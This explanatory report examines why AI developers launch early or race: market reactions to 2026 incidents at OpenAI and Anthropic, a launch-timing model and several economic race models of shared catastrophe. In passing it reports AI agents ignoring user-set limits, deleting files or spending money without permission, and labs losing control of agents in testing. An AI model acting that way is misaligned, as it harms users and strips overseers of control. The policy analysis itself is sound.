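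Anthropic's growth slowed sharply, from more than 140 percent in the second quarter, and the slowdown began around the time it disclosed its breaches. OpenAI's growth sped up despite a larger and more notorious incident, which makes it less likely that customers were punishing Anthropic for the breaches. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus by the blogger thezvi, attributes the slowdown mainly to customers disliking several of Anthropic's models and to OpenAI's Astra being impressive. Customers seem to have compared the products and given little weight to the incidents.

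Some customers may nevertheless have left because of the attack. OpenAI cut its prices aggressively and released better models in the same period, and either could have hidden the loss. Its revenue might have grown by 60 percent without the attack, but nobody can check. Customers who did care about the attack also had few good alternatives. Customers can easily punish a cheat when an honest competitor sells the same thing, but OpenAI's main rival admitted to break-ins of its own within weeks.

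The evidence on investors is no clearer. OpenAI was asking for a valuation of $1.4 trillion at the start of October (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round*), and by November it was completing a round at $1.25 trillion, about 11 percent less. The incidents might explain part of the gap, but so might the sharp sell-off in AI shares in early November, which The Business Times attributes to expectations of tougher rules for data centres. Companies also often ask for more than they get, so the asking price is a poor starting point.

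An event study could separate these influences, but it needs daily share prices, which neither company had when the break-ins became public. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027. The method also needs a long run of earlier prices, so researchers could apply it to Anthropic only for incidents from about October 2027 onwards. They could instead study listed companies that own part of Anthropic, such as Google and Amazon, but a loss of a few billion dollars would be hard to detect among everything else that moves those shares.

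Anthropic's share sale is the nearest substitute. Investors could read more than 90 pages of risks before buying. *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (CBS News) describes the company's warnings that its models might enter other companies' systems and that it could face lawsuits over the harm. Anthropic also warned that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and results (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). Investors still paid $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 first proposed, and the shares closed 17 percent higher on the first day (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Investors evidently expected the cost of such incidents to be small relative to the company's growth. They may still have marked the shares down a little for them, but the size of any discount can't be worked out from a single price.

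### Why did the developers hold back?

One reading of these cases is that AI follows the same pattern as pollution. Customers hardly reacted, investors kept raising their bids, and the only money that clearly went to outsiders was a legal settlement. The developers' other losses were voluntary. OpenAI paid almost nothing where the law could not force it to pay, as in Australia.

This reading is probably right about customers, but it doesn't explain the pauses. OpenAI and Anthropic delayed work that mattered to them, so a second reading is that they restrained themselves more than a narrow profit model predicts.

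Ordinary self-interest may be part of the answer. A model that ignores the limits its user sets is a bad product, because it may delete files or spend money without permission. That alone could have led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra and avoid a recall like General Electric's. The July attack also reached OpenAI's own infrastructure. In both cases, the fault that endangered outsiders was also a problem for the company or its customers.

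The law may also explain why OpenAI paused, even though it has not yet cost the company much. The fifteen attorneys general wrote to OpenAI two weeks before it announced its first pause. By late September the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, was investigating the whole industry, as Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). A company under such scrutiny benefits if it can tell a judge that it stopped when it saw the danger. It may also hope to head off stricter rules, and the leading developers signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House on 29 September. A profit model can include these motives if it counts the penalties a company expects as well as those it has paid.

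Staff could matter more in AI than in most industries. Anthropic has only about 5,300 employees, and thezvi calculates that each supports more than $6.6 million of annual revenue. That is an average, not the loss from one departure, but it suggests that a wave of resignations over safety would be very expensive. Anthropic's employees also hold special votes that, together with the founders' votes, can overrule the trust that elects most of the board. So a company might be careful about safety to keep its staff, even if its customers didn't care.

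The people in charge may also be worried. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the whole industry to slow down in September. On the day of the share sale he promised that "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He and his co-founders will control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, so outside shareholders could not easily force them to put profit first. However, thezvi finds the prospectus much less bold. In it, he argues, Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and makes clear that it will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

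How a company handles incidents that few people know about is a better test of its concern for outsiders than its public statements. When an outsider has no claim and customers haven't heard of the harm, only conscience or the fear of later exposure pushes a company to act. OpenAI noticed a breach in August but didn't tell Australia about it until September. California also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but made only 27 public. If that is true, customers couldn't react to most of them. But OpenAI also published a long report on the Hugging Face attack and let METR investigate. OpenAI and Anthropic both told Australia's parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report such breaches. A company might want that law because it cares about outsiders, or because it has begun to disclose its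 own incidents and doesn't want to be the only one.

Distinguishing these motives would require an incident that harms only outsiders, breaks no law and leaves customers satisfied, followed by a costly delay that nobody demanded. No case from 2025 or 2026 fits. The Medicare breach comes closest to meeting the first three conditions, but OpenAI is not known to have delayed anything because of it alone.

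## How much sooner does a company launch when others bear the loss?

If a company pays little beyond its legal bill when it harms outsiders, it has less reason to keep testing before it launches. The launch rule below estimates how much less, using hypothetical numbers, and was made for this reference as an illustration. It assumes that extra time only lowers the chance of serious harm, whereas in the model of Cohen and colleagues extra time makes a product more attractive to customers.

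### The launch rule

A company has a finished product that may contain a serious defect. Before testing, the chance that the product will cause serious harm is q₀. Testing lowers this chance at a steady rate k, so after t months the residual risk, meaning the probability of serious harm that remains at launch, is

residual risk = q₀ · exp(−k · t)

If k is 0.3 a month, each month of testing removes about 26 percent of whatever risk is left. Each month of delay costs the company d in wages and lost sales. If the harm happens, it costs L in total. The company bears a share s of L, its internal share, and outsiders bear the rest. The company's expected cost is then

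cost = d · t + q₀ · exp(−k · t) · s · L

One more month of testing costs d. It saves roughly k times the residual risk times s · L, the loss that the company would bear. The saving is large at first and shrinks as the risk falls, so the company should stop testing when the two are equal:

k · q₀ · exp(−k · t) · s · L = d

Rearranging this gives the residual risk at launch and the best launch date t*, where ln is the natural logarithm:

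residual risk at launch = d / (k · s · L)

t* = (1/k) · ln(k · q₀ · s · L / d)

Subtracting the two launch dates shows that a company that bears a share s of the loss launches ln(1/s)/k months sooner than one that bears all of it (s = 1). Its residual risk is 1/s times as high. L and d cancel out of both results, so a company that bears a twentieth of the loss launches with twenty times the risk, whether the loss is $100 billion or $1 trillion.

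Suppose the risk before testing is 20 percent, k is 0.3 a month, a month's delay costs $100 million and the harm would cost $100 billion. The table shows what the company does at different internal shares. The last column adds the cost of delay to the expected harm, whoever bears it.

| Share of the loss the company bears | Launch date | Residual risk | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 13.6 months | 0.33 percent | $1.7 billion |
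| 50 percent | 11.3 months | 0.67 percent | $1.8 billion |
| 20 percent | 8.3 months | 1.7 percent | $2.5 billion |
| 5 percent | 3.7 months | 6.7 percent | $7.0 billion |
| 1 percent | At once | 20 percent | $20 billion |

A company that bears 5 percent of the loss launches ten months sooner than one that bears all of it. Launching early saves the company about $680 million and raises the expected loss to outsiders by about $6 billion. When it launches, further testing would still reduce expected harm by $2 billion a month, at a cost of $100 million a month.

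When the internal share falls from 100 to 50 percent, the company launches only 2.3 months too early and the total cost rises by about $100 million. Most of the added cost comes when the share is already small. Raising it from 5 to 20 percent would cut the total cost from $7.0 billion to $2.5 billion, so a law or a market that made companies pay for a fifth of the harm would achieve most of what full payment would.

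With these numbers, the ten-month gap can grow to at most 13.6 months. A company that bears less than about 1.7 percent of the loss does no testing at all, because even the first month costs more than it saves the company. It can't launch any earlier if its share falls further.

A larger disaster makes both companies wait longer. If the harm would cost $1 trillion, the company that bears all of it tests for 21.3 months and the one that bears 5 percent tests for 11.3 months. In both cases the residual risk falls to a tenth of what it was, so the expected loss to outsiders is the same $6.3 billion as before. This assumes the company still bears 5 percent, or $50 billion, which it may not be able to pay.

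### An old formula with a new term

Software engineers have used almost the same formula for decades to decide when to stop looking for bugs. Nagaraju and Fiondella, in *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, trace it to Okumoto and Goel (1980). In their version, the expected number of faults replaces q₀, and the extra cost of fixing a fault after release instead of before replaces s · L. The formula has no internal share because the software maker pays for every fault.

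Awasthi and Chaudhary (2009), in *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing*, note that a company can count the cost of late delivery as part of the cost of testing. If this is high enough, then under their formula the company should do no testing. If faults after release are very expensive compared with the usefulness of the software, the company should never release it.

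Nagaraju and Fiondella also applied the formula to data from a real software project in which testers had found 397 faults. They assumed that a fault cost $100 to fix before release and $15,000 afterwards. In hindsight, the cheapest release date came after 79,397 units of testing time and cost $1.92 million. A manager who updated the formula as faults came in and released the software as soon as the formula indicated would have stopped testing after 30,500 units, at a cost of $2.32 million, about 21 percent more. Waiting until 51,000 units would have brought the cost within 0.3 percent of the minimum. This is only one project, and the calculation assumes that the testers had found every fault. But it shows that a company can launch too early even when it bears all the costs itself, because it trusts the first favourable estimate.

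### Could the early launch be right?

Several economic models of AI lead to the same conclusion in different ways. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy that can switch to a new technology one sector at a time. Nobody knows at first whether the technology will lead to a disaster, and each year without one makes a disaster less likely. A sector should switch when the gain in output outweighs the expected loss, including any damage from being unable to switch back. A private firm makes the same calculation but counts only its own share of the damage, so it switches earlier.

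In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20 percent and half of the sectors would be unable to switch back. Society should then take about 40 years to adopt the technology fully, or almost 60 if the technology improves faster, because its potential for damage grows with its abilities. These inputs are illustrative, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the number of years.

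They add that firms may also adopt the technology in the wrong order. They suggest AI-made disinformation on social media as an example, since it might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. The launch rule also produces the wrong order. If two products could each do $100 billion of harm, and the company would bear half the loss from one and 5 percent of the loss from the other, it would launch the second more than seven months before the first.

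In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) separate harm to buyers from harm to everyone else. Expected harm to buyers lowers the price by the same amount, but the developer bears harm to everyone else only as one member of the population. With N households and one developer, it bears 1/(N + 1) of this harm, which is almost nothing in a large country.

In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the developer can release a system to everyone immediately or try it on a small group first. When the possible harm to others is slight, the developer and society both prefer an immediate release. When the harm is so large that it outweighs even the system's value to its buyer, both prefer a trial. For harms between these extremes, the developer immediately releases a system that society would want to test first. Guerreiro and colleagues also find that society may prefer a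 more innovative system than the developer would choose, as long as it can test the system and withdraw it if necessary.

The result also holds when the company chooses how widely to use an AI system instead of when to launch it. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), a company decides how much AI to deploy and how much to spend on defending it against attackers. When outsiders bear part of the loss from a breach, the company deploys at least as much as society would want, and sometimes more. A regulator that can limit deployment but not control the company's defences has to rely more heavily on reducing deployment.

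The main objection to these models is that outsiders may also benefit from an early launch. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a firm keeps everything its sector produces, and Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the developer charges buyers all that the system is worth to them. The launch rule likewise treats the company's loss from delay as society's whole loss. But a drug company doesn't collect the full value of a cure, and the buyers of an AI model may gain far more from it than they pay.

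Suppose that customers would lose another $100 million for every month they had to wait. The best launch date for society would then be 11.3 months instead of 13.6. For the 3.7-month launch to be right, a month's delay would have to cost society a total of $2 billion, twenty times what it costs the company. In general, a company that bears 5 percent of the harm launches at the right time if it also receives 5 percent of the benefit of launching. Whether developers launch too early therefore depends on how their share of the harm compares with their share of the benefit, and neither is easy to measure. Delay can also cost a company more than it costs society, because some of the sales the company loses by waiting go to its rivals.

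### Does ordinary testing protect outsiders as well?

Companies already test products to protect their customers, and those tests might also find faults that would hurt outsiders. How much outsiders benefit depends on how quickly the tests find each kind of fault.

Suppose that a product may have two unrelated defects and that, before testing, each has a 20 percent chance of causing harm. The ordinary defect would do $5 billion of harm to customers, and the company would bear all of it through refunds and lost sales. The catastrophic defect would do $100 billion of harm to outsiders, and the company would bear none of it. The company has the same $5 billion at stake as when it bore 5 percent of a $100 billion loss, so it again tests for 3.7 months.

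If testing reduces the ordinary risk at a rate of 0.3 a month but the catastrophic risk at only 0.03, the ordinary risk falls by two thirds, from 20 to 6.7 percent, while the catastrophic risk falls by only about 10 percent, to 17.9 percent. Testing long enough to remove 90 percent of the ordinary risk would remove only 21 percent of the catastrophic risk. Halving the catastrophic risk would take 23 months of testing, by which time the company would have removed 99.9 percent of the ordinary risk.

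Nobody knows the true ratio between the two rates, but there are reasons to expect tests to find catastrophic defects more slowly. *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (Brady, Anderson and Ball, 1999) points out that testers tend to concentrate on the way they expect people to use a program, or on the areas they know best. If they spend all their time on a tenth of a uniform program, that tenth ends up as reliable as if they had run ten times as many tests on the whole program, and the bugs elsewhere remain. The paper reports that when a team passes on its "tested" software, another tester often finds important bugs quite quickly. A catastrophic defect that appears only in unusual conditions, or only when an attacker looks for it, is likely to lie outside the area testers concentrate on.

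The same paper makes a somewhat reassuring argument. Testers reach rarely used parts of a program less often, but so do users, so a bug there adds no more to the overall failure rate than a bug in a busy part. This assumes that people use the program as the testers did. It also counts all failures equally, however severe, so it is little help in judging a fault that would be unacceptable even once.

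Ordinary testing protects outsiders well if the same fault causes both ordinary and catastrophic harm, as when an AI agent ignores its limits. If tests reduced both risks at a rate of 0.3 a month, 3.7 months of testing would remove two thirds of the catastrophic risk as well. If they reduced the catastrophic risk at half that rate, they would remove 42 percent of it. Outsiders are also safer if a catastrophe would harm the company and its customers too, because the company would then test for longer. In a footnote, Askell and colleagues accept that a company would not treat such a disaster as somebody else's problem, though it might still give it too little weight.

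A company can also design tests specifically for catastrophic defects. AI developers already do some of this, as in the hacking test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. With the slow tests in the example, a company that bore the whole catastrophic loss would wait almost 60 months before launching, at an expected cost of $9.3 billion. With tests that reduced the catastrophic risk at a rate of 0.3 a month, it would wait 13.6 months, at an expected cost of $1.7 billion, so it would pay up to $7.6 billion to develop them. A company that cared only about profit and bore none of the loss would pay nothing for them. The internal share therefore affects which tests a company develops as well as how long it runs them.

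### Which assumptions matter most?

The launch rule assumes that every month of delay costs the same, but in Cohen and colleagues' model, waiting becomes less attractive as time passes. If the cost of delay doubled to $200 million a month after six months, a company that bore the whole loss would launch after 11.3 months instead of 13.6. A company that bore 5 percent would still launch after 3.7 months, so the gap would shrink from ten months to less than eight. If delay became cheaper over time, the gap would grow.

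The cost of delay also affects how long a company tests. The rough estimate for OpenAI above was $77 million a week, or about $330 million a month. At that cost, with the other numbers unchanged, a company that bore the whole loss would test for 9.6 months. A company that bore 5 percent of it would not test at all, because testing pays only for companies that bear more than about 5.6 percent.

The steady decline in risk is a stronger assumption. According to *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013), the standard software model assumes that testers are equally likely to find each remaining fault and that they repair every fault instantly and perfectly. Brady, Anderson and Ball find that each bug disappears at a steady rate, but that the rate differs between bugs. Testers find the easy bugs first, so progress on a large system slows. After t tests the failure rate is roughly proportional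 to 1/t, a pattern first measured in IBM's mainframe operating systems.

Suppose the risk is 20 percent after one month of testing and falls as 1/t from there, to 10 percent after two months and 5 percent after four. The launch date that minimises the company's cost is now the square root of 0.2 · s · L / d. A company that bears the whole $100 billion loss launches after 14.1 months with a risk of 1.4 percent, and one that bears 5 percent launches after 3.2 months with a risk of 6.3 percent. These dates are close to the earlier ones, but the second company's risk is now 4.5 times the first's instead of twenty times. The gap between the dates also grows with the loss. If the loss were $1 trillion, the two companies would launch after 45 months and 10 months, almost three years apart. The earlier result that the gap is the same for any L and d therefore depends on the steady decline, and for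 very large losses it may understate how early companies launch.

Both versions of the rule also assume that testing before launch lowers the risk. If the tests reveal nothing, a delay does little good. Guerreiro and colleagues mention an argument that society may learn about the harms of AI mainly by using it, in which case faster adoption could be better, especially if it is reversible.

Finally, the launch rule describes a company with no rivals. A company with rivals can launch too early even if it counts the full cost of its own ruin. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a disaster would ruin both the launching company and its competitor, but the launching company doesn't count its competitor's ruin.

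## What does a race add when a disaster would hit every competitor?

A polluter can pay its legal bill and carry on, but a company that a catastrophe would destroy along with outsiders stands to lose its whole value. Under the launch rule, this is a strong reason to be careful. Suppose an AI disaster would do $100 trillion of harm, including the loss of a developer worth $1 trillion, somewhat less than OpenAI's valuation in November. The developer's internal share is then only 1 percent, but with the other numbers unchanged, it would still test for 21.3 months and launch with a residual risk of 0.03 percent. A developer that bore the whole loss would test for 36.7 months.

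In a race, a developer that waits may lose the market to a competitor, which may then cause the disaster the developer was trying to avoid. Researchers have built several models of races in which one accident ruins everybody, and they disagree about how much the fear of ruin slows competitors down.

### How much does a team mind losing?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team whose capability minus s is highest wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Capability mostly decides the race when μ is large, but a team can easily win by skimping on safety when μ is small.

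A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is a race in which no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Suppose each of n teams has chosen the same s, and one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount x. Its chance of winning rises by x/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s · e to it, so it gains x · s · e/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk x of disaster, which costs it x/n. The teams settle where the gain equals the cost:

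s = μ / (e · n)

If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50 percent, and five teams choose 0.2, so the risk is 80 percent. If enmity (e) falls to 0.5, two teams choose complete safety, and the risk with five teams falls to 60 percent.

More surprisingly, knowledge makes the race more dangerous. The table shows the risk the formulas give when μ is 2 and e is 1.

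| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 percent | 60 percent |
| Only its own capability | 33 percent | 67 percent |
| Everyone's capability | 42 percent | 67 percent |

A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks if it is weak, to make up for its weakness. If everyone's capability is public, the leader can see how close the runner-up is and cuts safety when the lead is small. Armstrong and colleagues find that the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, but which of the other two cases is safer varies.

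Adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. More teams can then be safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats many rivals. When μ is 10 and e is 1, the risk is 1.3 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five.

These teams risk their own ruin because losing to a rival is also bad. How much risk they take depends on how bad losing is compared with a disaster, so in this model a worse shared disaster makes them more careful. If a disaster became twice as bad for everybody and nothing else changed, that would have the same effect as halving e, and the two teams that ran a 50 percent risk would become completely safe.

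### Three labs and one prize

The teams in that model choose once, and timing plays no part. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds time to the race and asks how much of the speed comes from the prize and how much from each lab's neglect of the danger it creates for others. The paper is a November 2026 preprint. Gan, an economist, used Anthropic's Claude to derive the algebra and write the simulations, and checked the output.

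The race covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent, so a lab chooses only how to split the rest between capability research and customers.

The hazard is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Part of it comes from having a powerful model in use, and grows with the number of months. The rest comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety research lowers both, and in Gan's numbers a year of it cuts all later hazard to about 36 percent of what it would have been. Slowing down therefore lets a lab know more when it reaches each dangerous stage, but the lab also spends longer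 there. Monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H), so an H of 1.39 gives a 75 percent probability.

V, the "value of a month", is how much one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard. It is 0.083 at full speed and gets smaller as the labs slow down. If safety research taught the labs nothing, V would be negative, and neither racing labs nor a regulator would have reason to slow down.

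A catastrophe at any lab wipes out all of them. If no catastrophe happens, every lab keeps a business of equal value, and one also wins a prize worth three times as much. Each month by which a lab arrives before a rival multiplies its odds against that rival by exp(κ), where κ is 0.075. A lab that arrives a year before two tied rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time, compared with a third if all three arrive together.

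Now suppose that one lab considers arriving a month sooner. Its research produces 1/N of the industry's hazard, where N is the number of labs, so it adds V/N to the hazard that threatens its own business. In return it gets its money a month earlier, which is worth the monthly interest rate r. It also gets better odds of the prize, which are worth κ(N − 1)π/N, where π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to win. The lab stops speeding up when the cost equals the gain:

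V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Multiplying by N gives Gan's condition for racing labs:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With three labs, r at 0.25 percent and π at one half, the right-hand side is 0.75 + 7.5 = 8.25 percent. A racing lab accepts a month's delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard by at least that much.

A common rule sets one limit on development speed for every competitor. All the labs then arrive together, so a delay doesn't lower anyone's odds of winning, and the hazard falls by the full V. The labs keep gaining from delay until V has dropped to r, or 0.25 percent, which is one thirty-third of the racing figure.

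Gan also works out two intermediate cases. In the first, the labs still ignore the danger to each other, but the prize goes to a random lab regardless of which arrives first. In the second, the labs still compete for the prize, but each counts all the hazard it adds, as if it had to compensate its rivals for their losses. The length of the takeoff period in the second case comes from applying Gan's formula to the research share.

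| | V at which labs stop slowing down | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 8.25 percent | 50 percent | 18 months | 75 percent |
| Prize, but each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 2.75 percent | 3.1 percent | 37 months | 33 percent |
| No contest for the prize | 0.75 percent | 0.33 percent | 55 months | 12 percent |
| Common rule | 0.25 percent | 0.06 percent | 69 months | 6 percent |

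### Why the contest's share depends on the order

Moving from the race to the common rule lowers the risk from 75 to 6 percent, a drop of 69 percentage points. The contest's share of that drop depends on which change comes first. If the contest is removed first, the risk falls to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the drop, and making the labs count each other's losses removes the last few points. If the labs count each other's losses first, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then lowers it to 6 percent, which is 39 percent of the drop. Gan also reports the average of the two shares, 65 percent.

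Neither order of removing the two forces is more correct, because their effects multiply. With the contest alone, a lab would slow down only if V were at least 2.5 percent. Because the lab also counts only a third of the hazard, that threshold rises to 7.5 percent. Removing either force therefore eliminates most of the damage they do together, so whichever is removed first is credited with most of the reduction.

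The numbers are illustrative. The 75 percent risk and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and Gan picked κ so that racing labs would spend exactly half their computing power on capability research. The race row in the table is therefore an assumption, and the other rows follow from it. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, and the contest explains 69 or 20 percent of the difference depending on the order, or 44 percent on average. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of only 5 to 10 percent for catastrophe, though not specifically for a full-speed takeoff. If the risk is below about 12 percent, the fit fails, because interest and the neglected hazard would push the labs past spending half their computing power on capability research even without a prize.

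These results leave out outsiders' losses, even under the common rule. That rule maximises the combined value of the three labs, so 6 percent is the risk the labs would choose to run with their own businesses. If outsiders would lose nine times as much as all the labs together and gain nothing from an earlier arrival, it would be right to keep slowing down until V was a tenth as large, 0.025 percent. But outsiders might gain a great deal from better AI, and Gan leaves out those gains too, so we can't tell from the model whether the common rule is too strict or too loose.

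### Can a lab slow down alone?

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026. In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone reduces the overall risk, but not by very much. If one lab cuts its capability research to the level of the common rule, its two rivals go from 50 to 35 percent and the overall risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. That is 27 percent of the reduction the same limit would achieve if it bound all three labs. A promise by all three to slow down wouldn't last without enforcement, because each would gain by speeding up again.

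Even a common rule that could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months would lower the risk to 47 percent.

Complete openness would also work in the model. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each lab's research would push all of them forward together, so each would take the whole hazard into account. The labs would then choose the pace that the common rule would set, even without the rule. Gan points out that real publication is late and incomplete, and that it would also help foreign rivals. The model defines catastrophe as the labs themselves losing control of AI, so it leaves out the danger that somebody else uses the published findings to do harm.

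Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026. Its signatories, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, commit to internal controls on their models, a team that makes sure the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan argues that it will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from arriving early.

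The accord might still make the race safer by getting the labs to work harder on safety, but they would cancel part of the benefit by going faster. If every lab raised safety research from 5 to 25 percent of its computing power, the labs would also raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent, leaving less for customers. The risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent, or to 4 percent if a common rule also applied. Writing the accord into law would make its controls binding but would still let each lab choose its speed.

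This reading follows almost directly from the model's setup. The labs choose only how much to spend on capability research, so a measure that doesn't limit that spending can hardly slow them. The model leaves out the possibility that an auditor's bad report could lead a board to delay a training run, in which case the accord would affect speed. Gan accepts that the model doesn't measure how well the audits would work.

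### When the size of the disaster stops mattering

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first posted in December 2025, contains the bleakest result. Two players, which could be companies or countries, are each ready to launch an AI system. The first to launch takes the whole prize W. The system is safe with probability p, and if it isn't, both players lose D. Launching costs I. In simplified notation, the payoffs are

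launch: p · W − (1 − p) · D − I

wait while the rival launches: −(1 − p) · D

A player who waits runs the same risk of ruin as one who launches, so D cancels out of the comparison between waiting and launching. Launching is better whenever W is more than I/p.

Suppose that launching costs $100 billion, the system is 80 percent likely to be safe, and a disaster would cost each player $5 trillion. Each player will launch if the prize is worth more than $125 billion, but launching loses money on average unless the prize is worth more than $1.375 trillion. The paper calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where players race to launch even though they expect it to hurt them. If the disaster would cost $10 trillion, the upper limit rises to $2.625 trillion and the lower limit stays at $125 billion. A worse disaster widens the region but does not delay the launch.

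This result is the opposite of the one in Armstrong and colleagues' *Racing to the Precipice*, because in that model a team that takes more care lowers the chance of a disaster if it wins. In the suicide region, holding back changes nothing, because the rival immediately launches a system that is just as dangerous. If the rival would otherwise have waited and used the time to make its system safer, D would matter again. The result therefore fits the last days of a race better than the years before them. According to the paper on the suicide region, a player who could verify that its rival was far from launching would go back to weighing the risk, but such checks could also set off a sprint near the end, when a player learns that its rival is almost ready.

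The incentive to race grows if each player thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a player believes that its own system is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 percent. It then expects to save $500 billion by launching first, even if the prize is worth nothing. If the disaster cost $10 trillion, the saving would be $1 trillion, so the more a player expects to lose in a disaster, the stronger its reason to hurry. According to the paper, public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI reflect this reasoning.

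In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between safety and speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence first. They also find that above a critical market size, firms race even though success has a negative expected value for them. Giving each firm more resources always brings the breakthrough forward, but whether this raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the market is above or below that critical size. Splitting the industry's resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, which raises the risk.

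Gan finds the same pattern when each lab has its own computing power instead of a share of a fixed amount. The risk is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three, and 81 percent with four or five, which spend all they can on capability. Mergers might therefore make a race safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues include consolidation among the policies that can help in some circumstances, along with ways for firms to commit themselves and cautious entry by the public sector.

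### Can rivals restrain each other?

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, are more hopeful. They wrote their model after Anthropic's chief executive called in September for the industry to slow down, and they ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government's help. Each firm can change its speed at any moment and can see how capable its rival is. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research, rises at a fixed rate slower than a firm's top speed. There is no danger while the leading firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits, and this risk usually grows with the distance from the threshold.

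The firms race when the risk is low and pace themselves when it is high. When pacing, firms that are level advance only as fast as safety research does, and a firm that is ahead stops at some distance above the threshold until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both stable, so whether the firms race depends on what each expects the other to do. Faster safety research makes pacing more likely but can't guarantee it.

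If the risk above the threshold is constant, pacing is more profitable for both firms only if the yearly disaster rate from racing exceeds the profit growth that racing adds. Suppose each firm's profits would grow by 8 percent a year if both raced and by 2 percent if both paced themselves. Pacing is then more profitable only if the disaster rate from racing exceeds 6 percent a year. At 5 percent, two well-informed and patient firms would still do better by racing, however many outsiders the disaster would kill.

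Seeing a rival's progress helps firms hold back in Fudenberg and Koh's model, whereas knowing a rival's strength made teams reckless in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they can't react to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm holds back partly because its rival would notice a sprint and respond. If firms can hide new capabilities for a while, one that sprints can build a longer lead before the other reacts, which makes pacing harder to sustain. This is an argument for making developers disclose capabilities they have built but not yet released, though it is weaker if the race is already in its final sprint.

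### What people do in a simple race

All of these models assume that the racers calculate perfectly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested what people actually do. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each played the role of a company in one race against another participant.

In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them a step and a half and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which it had a 20 percent chance of ending each round. The player further ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared them. But a winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which that player had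 chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Players faced this risk only if they won or tied, and their choices could not cause a disaster for the rival or any outsider.

In the 90 percent group, two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 units each, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7. But a player who always chose Safe against an opponent who always chose Unsafe could expect only about 5, so a player who expected the other to choose Unsafe throughout had a small reason to do the same.

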